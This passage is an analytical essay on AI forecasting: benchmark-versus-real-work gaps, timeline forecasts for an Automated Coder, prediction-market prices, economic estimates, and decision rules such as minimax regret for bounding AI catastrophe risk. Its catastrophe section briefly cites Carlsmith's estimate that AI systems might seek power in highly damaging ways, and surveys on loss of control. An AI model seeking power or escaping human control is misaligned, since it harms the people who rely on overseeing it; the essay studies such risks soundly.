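Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides direct evidence against that assumption. Hong tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble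 picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

METR found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

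These results show that scores on checkable tasks overstate performance elsewhere, but they don't show that the gap will last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) described the first round of the staff tasks in October, when the two leading models averaged 65 percent. Epoch is also only one small employer, and its work is mostly research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a constant factor of 33 also applied at a 50 percent success rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working month on real work about 18 months later than on test tasks. Naam argues that this gap is growing,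 and if it grew as fast as the test horizons, real-work horizons would not lengthen. However, employees choose which tasks to give an AI, so company records are not a random sample of work either.

Forecasters who expect the same test scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive if they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize.

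### What forecasters predict

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes unusually detailed forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. They use "AGI" to mean AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

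In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full distributions for the date of an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. The dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
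|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The ranges overlap and each forecaster admits considerable doubt, so these are not dueling certitudes. But Kokotajlo's range is about 3 years wide and Lifland's is 43, even though the three forecasters worked together from much the same evidence. The difference must come largely from judgments that the evidence does not settle.

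In one of their methods, the date depends heavily on a single input, the speedup that AI now gives software engineers. They assume that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder, which give May 2028. Based on a METR study, he treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the present speedup, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with a present speedup of 1.04 and September 2027 with one of 4. This input can at least be measured, so better studies of engineers could narrow the range.

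Other inputs are harder to measure. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought a one-year time horizon at 80 percent success would be enough, rather than the three years he had previously required. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, the three forecasters were saying it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

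The latest revision was larger. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

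They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to the best human team, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates for the AI researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate recent trends and would all be wrong if those trends broke, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

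### Certainty in the shape of a distribution

A forecaster who publishes a wide distribution is more open about uncertainty than one who gives a single year. But the distribution still assigns exact probabilities, and it can contain assumptions as unsupported as any point estimate. Dominitz and Manski make this objection to Donald Rubin's 1977 proposal that researchers put probabilities on different assumptions about missing survey answers. They consider this incredible certitude because researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing the probabilities.

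In the time-horizon example, a forecaster might believe only that the doubling time is between 2.4 and 7.2 months. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 45 percent chance that the horizon reaches 167 hours within a year. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the logarithm of the doubling time, the chance is 59 percent. Adding a 20 percent chance that progress stops first lowers these figures to 36 and 47 percent. The range alone gives no reason to prefer any of the four figures over the others.

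Forecasters can reply that they are reporting their own beliefs, not what the data prove, and that people who must act need probabilities. This defense is fair when the author labels the forecast as a personal judgment, but weaker once readers treat the median as a finding. Forecasters could help by publishing a range of probabilities, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, or by showing how the median moves when the shape changes.

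A forecast that gives a date but no probability is harder to assess. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements imply a chance above 50 percent, while others are less clear.

### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Dominitz and Manski quote him as an early example of the kind of prediction made today. More than six decades later, leading models still fall short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

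*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also projected faster progress than has occurred, though by a much smaller margin. It described superhuman AI emerging during 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 they put progress at 70 to 90 percent of that pace.

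Most other recent errors were in the opposite direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

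Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd himself had forecast a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027. He found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly.

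Forecasts given as ranges can also be wrong. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

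Moving every date earlier to correct for past errors would add another assumption. A reader who had graded Simon's forecasts in 1980 would have wanted to move every date later. Todd's forecasts cover a short period of rapid progress, and many concern test scores and revenue, so they are better evidence about next year's test scores than about the date of full automation.

### What a market price reveals

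People also use prediction markets to forecast AI. A contract might pay $1 if some event happens by 2030, and traders often read a price of 30 cents as a 30 percent chance. Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that, under one simple model of trading, the price gives only a range for the traders' average belief.

He assumes that traders care only about expected profit, that each has a small budget, and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Let p be the price of a contract that pays if the event happens. A contract that pays if it does not happen then costs 1 − p. Everyone who thinks the event more likely than p spends their whole budget on the first contract, and everyone who thinks it less likely spends theirs on the second. Let F be the share of traders in the more confident group. Each contract needs a trader on the other side, so the numbers bought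 must match:

F / p = (1 − F) / (1 − p), which gives F = p

A price of 0.30 therefore means that 30 percent of traders believe the chance is above 0.30 and 70 percent believe it is below. The average belief is lowest if the confident traders are barely above p and the rest are at 0. It is highest if the confident traders are at 1 and the rest are barely below p:

p² ≤ average belief ≤ p + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²

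At a price of 0.30, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.51.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that traders who dislike risk do not bet everything on a small difference of opinion. If their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, each stakes an amount proportional to the gap between their belief and the price. If wealth and beliefs are also unrelated, the price that balances the stakes on the two sides equals the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices were usually close to the average belief under several other plausible assumptions too.

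Their account of traders is more realistic than the assumption of all-or-nothing betting, so Manski's full range is probably too wide for most markets. His result still shows that the price alone cannot establish the average belief, and researchers would also have to study how traders bet. Even a perfect measure of the average belief about AI in 2030 would only measure opinion.

### Estimates of the effect on the economy

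Two early estimates of AI's economic effects look like dueling certitudes. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, put the gain in US productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

Those headline figures measure different things. Goldman's is for world gross domestic product (GDP), while Acemoglu's is for US total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Goldman also counted its ten years from widespread adoption. But the forecasts still differ when they measure the same quantity. In a 2024 Goldman comparison, the bank's own economists expected AI to add about 6 percent to US GDP over a decade, and Acemoglu expected about 1 percent.

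Acemoglu's calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes by the average cost saving on those tasks. He took 19.9 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, assumed that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, and put the saving at 14.4 percent of their total cost:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The first two numbers imply that AI changes 4.6 percent of tasks, while Goldman assumed that AI would eventually automate about 25 percent. Putting Goldman's share into Acemoglu's formula raises his result from 0.66 to 3.6 percent, so the difference in shares accounts for much of the gap. Goldman's economists also counted gains from displaced workers moving to new kinds of work.

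The label fits the headlines better than the research. Goldman also published scenarios with much smaller and larger effects, depending on how capable AI became and how many jobs it automated. Acemoglu gave a lower figure of 0.53 percent for the case in which AI's future tasks are harder than its early ones, and a range for GDP that depended on investment. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with other values from the research literature and found gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.7 to 13 percent over ten years. The formula is therefore compatible with a minor effect or a very large one.

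Claims from 2026 can also easily seem to conflict when they are about different things. In October, Todd noted that AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. He was describing the economy so far, while Lifland and colleagues are predicting what AI will be able to do by 2028, so both could be right.

To estimate AI's effect on output from its abilities, a forecaster has to assume how quickly businesses will adopt it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI could do 40 percent of the economy's tasks at a saving of 30 percent. Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 1.2 percent if businesses used AI for a tenth of those tasks, and 10.8 percent if they used it for nine-tenths. The formula is an approximation for modest changes. It would be a poor guide to an economy in which AI did all white-collar work, because the costs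 of the remaining tasks, the supply of computing power and the kinds of goods people buy could all change at once.

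## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be bounded, and how should one act on the bounds?

Group estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe run from about 0.1 percent to about 50 percent, depending on whom researchers ask and how they define a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts debated in teams and wrote out their reasons, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked about half of them the question shown here. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for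 leaders in AI safety polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Skeptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
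| Concerned group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

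Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For the death of more than 10 percent of people, the medians rose to 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold, which a financial loss of $100 billion could meet. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the 272 experts in that study put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent.

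Wording affects forecasts even when the outcome is the same. Grace and colleagues asked a separate random group about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The median was 10 percent, twice the figure for AI advances in general, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

The choice of respondents matters too. People who attend a summit on existential security have usually already decided that the risk is serious. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues asked.

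### Why a range of opinions is not a bound

An identification region contains the true value whenever the data are accurate and the assumptions hold. The lowest and highest figures in the table are not bounds in this sense, because the true risk lies outside them if the forecasts are all too high or all too low, and a survey cannot rule that out.

Forecasters sometimes make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared forecasts with results on four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress.

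Close agreement among forecasts is not a safe basis for bounds either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question the researchers had answered. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data, including published expert polls. If so, their answers add little information to the polls, and their range is narrower because of copying.

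Manski's bound for missing answers does apply to what researchers think. Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working addresses and received replies from 15 percent. They chose at random which respondents saw the extinction question, so only the people who ignored the survey pose a serious problem. Assuming nothing about those people, the average answer among everyone contacted lies between

0.162 × 0.15 ≈ 0.024 and 0.024 + 0.85 ≈ 0.874

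The data put no limits on the median, because more than half of the answers are missing. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they found no sign of a large bias in their checks. If non-respondents' average is within 5 points of respondents' (an illustrative limit), the overall average is between 12 and 20 percent. Even if every researcher replied, the survey would measure only what researchers believe about the risk.

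A bound on the risk itself needs an assumption about the world, since with no observed cases the data allow any probability from 0 to 1. One approach is to divide the event into steps. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who gave a 65 percent chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070. He gave an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build them, and a 40 percent chance that systems that do not seek power would be much harder to build than attractive ones that do. Finally, he gave a 65 percent chance that some would seek power in highly damaging ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion in damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the overall chance is

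0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

If each figure could be 20 points higher or lower, the product would lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.43. The 20-point margin is again only an illustration. Unlike polling, this method lets people argue about one step at a time, and a well-supported upper limit on any step also limits the product. But the result covers only one route to catastrophe, so it cannot cap the total risk.

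### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that neither past events nor established theory makes these estimates reliable enough to provide one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

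That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record gives little reason to trust it, because scoring would hardly ever expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

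This makes the problem look harder than it is, because only one in a hundred of those events is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are almost impossible. Probably none will happen, but if the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 5 percent. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggeration by testing people only on rare events. They would still have to assume that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI.

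The tournament's results so far offer little support for that kind of assumption. After 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

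### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, can reply that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government never states one. If a restriction costs one-twentieth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, a government that rejects it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 5 percent. If the government states that number, others can at least criticize it.

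Bayesians also have evidence that precise numbers are useful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. When they rounded the probabilities into categories matching common verbal expressions, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision helped most with very rare events. An event's uniqueness also doesn't rule out forecasting it in principle. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, depending on what one compares it with.

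These results are a good reason to ask political forecasters for numbers instead of words. They are weaker evidence about AI extinction, because researchers could check the geopolitical forecasts against what happened. For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. The superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100, and the best experts gave 0.24 percent. Both figures were far below their groups' medians. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may simply know each other's views well, since they are a small community and often discuss forecasts.

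Manski replies to Bayesians that a probability distribution needs a credible basis. A government's refusal to restrict AI also reveals less than the Bayesian suggests, because it is consistent with any probability of catastrophe below 5 percent, and with a rule such as minimax regret that assigns no probabilities to the possible situations.

Bayesian theorists can derive exact probabilities by requiring a person's choices to be consistent across many hypothetical situations. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) respond that they want to improve actual decisions and do not value such consistency for its own sake.

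But a range needs a credible basis as much as a distribution does. Dominitz and Manski accept that choosing the state space is subjective. The choice can matter more under minimax regret than in a Bayesian analysis, because a Bayesian can give an extreme possibility a tiny weight, while someone using minimax regret must either include it fully or leave it out.

### An invented decision

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units of welfare. A restriction on AI would prevent it entirely, at a cost of 5. The government believes that the probability of catastrophe, p, is between 0.001 and 0.30. The expected loss is 100p if it proceeds and 5 if it restricts, so restricting is better when p is above 0.05. The largest possible regrets are

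- proceed: 100 × 0.30 − 5 = 25
- restrict: 5 − 100 × 0.001 = 4.9

Minimax regret therefore restricts. It would proceed if the upper limit on p fell below 0.099.

With two actions and losses that change in proportion to p, the rule compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold, as it did for hospital patients. Here the midpoint is about 15 percent and the threshold is 5 percent. Changing the lower limit from 0.1 percent to zero would lower the midpoint by only 0.05 percentage points. Changing the upper limit from 30 percent to 8 percent would lower it by 11 points, to about 4 percent, and reverse the decision.

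So the choice depends mainly on the upper limit, which is also what people dispute most. If the government used the two medians from the 2022 tournament as its limits, the midpoint would be 1.7 percent and it would proceed. If it used the estimates of the two groups from 2023, the midpoint would be 10 percent and it would restrict. Neither decision follows from the data, because neither pair of limits is an identification region.

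A government may also be able to impose only part of the restriction. If it imposes a fraction *a*, and both the cost and the reduction in risk are proportional to *a*, its largest regret is the greater of 25 × (1 − *a*) and 4.9 × *a*. The two are equal when *a* is about 84 percent, which lowers the largest regret to 4.1. But proportionality is a strong assumption. If a single unrestricted project could cause the catastrophe, restricting 84 percent of projects might achieve very little.

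Other changes to the example can reverse the result:

| Version of the example | Largest regret if it proceeds | Largest regret if it restricts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 4.9 | Restrict |
| Upper limit on p is 0.08 | 3 | 4.9 | Proceed |
| Restriction costs 20 | 10 | 19.9 | Proceed |
| Restriction only halves the risk | 10 | 4.95 | Restrict |
| Restriction halves the risk but adds a 0 to 10 percent chance of an equally costly disaster | 10 | 14.95 | Proceed |

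The last row resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions could be dangerous. Its 10 percent limit would need a defense, as would the 30 percent limit on p.

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey on AI and national security, 61 percent of respondents thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached the limit they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. The figure does not distinguish respondents who thought the risk was high from those who would tolerate very little.

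It is also less clear what the true p would be for an AI catastrophe than for the hospital's patient. A patient's risk is the share of similar patients who fall ill, but there is no population of similar civilizations. The government could drop p and consider only two situations, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The largest regret would then be 95 for proceeding and 5 for restricting. Under minimax regret, the government would choose a fully effective restriction whenever the loss from restricting was below 50, however unlikely the catastrophe, as long as it still considered catastrophe possible. The rule gives a more moderate answer only when the government can defend limits on the probability.

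### Climate models and possibilities left off the list

Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio have used minimax regret to study another global risk, climate change. Climate models differ in how they represent processes such as cloud formation, so their forecasts differ. Scientists often average the forecasts, sometimes giving each model equal weight. Manski objects that equal weighting has no compelling basis, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has acknowledged that no universal, robust method of weighting exists.

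In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio treated six prominent models as six possible situations and compared climate policies by their maximum regret. In 2022 they added a range of discount rates, which determine how much costs and benefits in the distant future count. Lower rates favor faster cuts in emissions.

AI forecasters have no comparable set of models. Climate models are based on physics, and scientists can check them against temperature records. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation, without quantitative models. A government that applied the same rule to six experts' opinions instead of the six climate models would have much less evidence for its decision.

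Even the list of climate models may be too short. Dominitz and Manski now write that nothing justifies the belief that one of the six is correct. In their November 2026 paper, they propose a way to handle possibilities that are hard either to include or to exclude. The decision maker gives each situation s a degree of membership, μ(s), between 0 and 1. Zero means the situation is impossible. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one, so a person can raise one without lowering another. Minimax regret then multiplies the regret in each situation by its degree of membership:

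min over c in C of { max over s in U of μ(s) × [ max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }

Here U is the list of all the situations that the decision maker can describe.

In the AI example, suppose the government gives full membership to probabilities up to 8 percent and a membership of 0.1 to those between 8 and 30 percent. The largest weighted regret from proceeding is then 3, at 8 percent, because the weighted regret at 30 percent is only 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. The largest regret from restricting is still 4.9, so the government proceeds. If the membership were 0.2, the largest weighted regret from proceeding would be 5 and the government would restrict.

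The method lets a government take a doubtful possibility seriously without treating it like the others. But the decision depends on whether the government sets the membership at 0.1 or 0.2, and Dominitz and Manski offer no formula for choosing. They say that in medicine the choice would take clinical judgment. They plan to study whether real decision makers can assign such numbers and find them useful.

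They also allow for a residual state, meaning "none of the above." Nobody can say exactly how an action would turn out in an undescribed state, so they only bound how much better one action could be than another. Suppose the upper bound on p is 0.08, so the government would proceed if it ignored the residual state. Suppose also that in the residual state, restricting AI is never worse than proceeding and could be better by up to 95 units. The government would then restrict if it gave the residual state a membership above about 0.05.

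Dominitz and Manski connect this reasoning to the precautionary principle, which favors safe options over those that could bring unpleasant surprises. The principle can guide a choice only if one option is safer. If restricting AI could lead to a surprise as bad as any that could come from not restricting it, the residual state would give the government no reason to prefer restriction.
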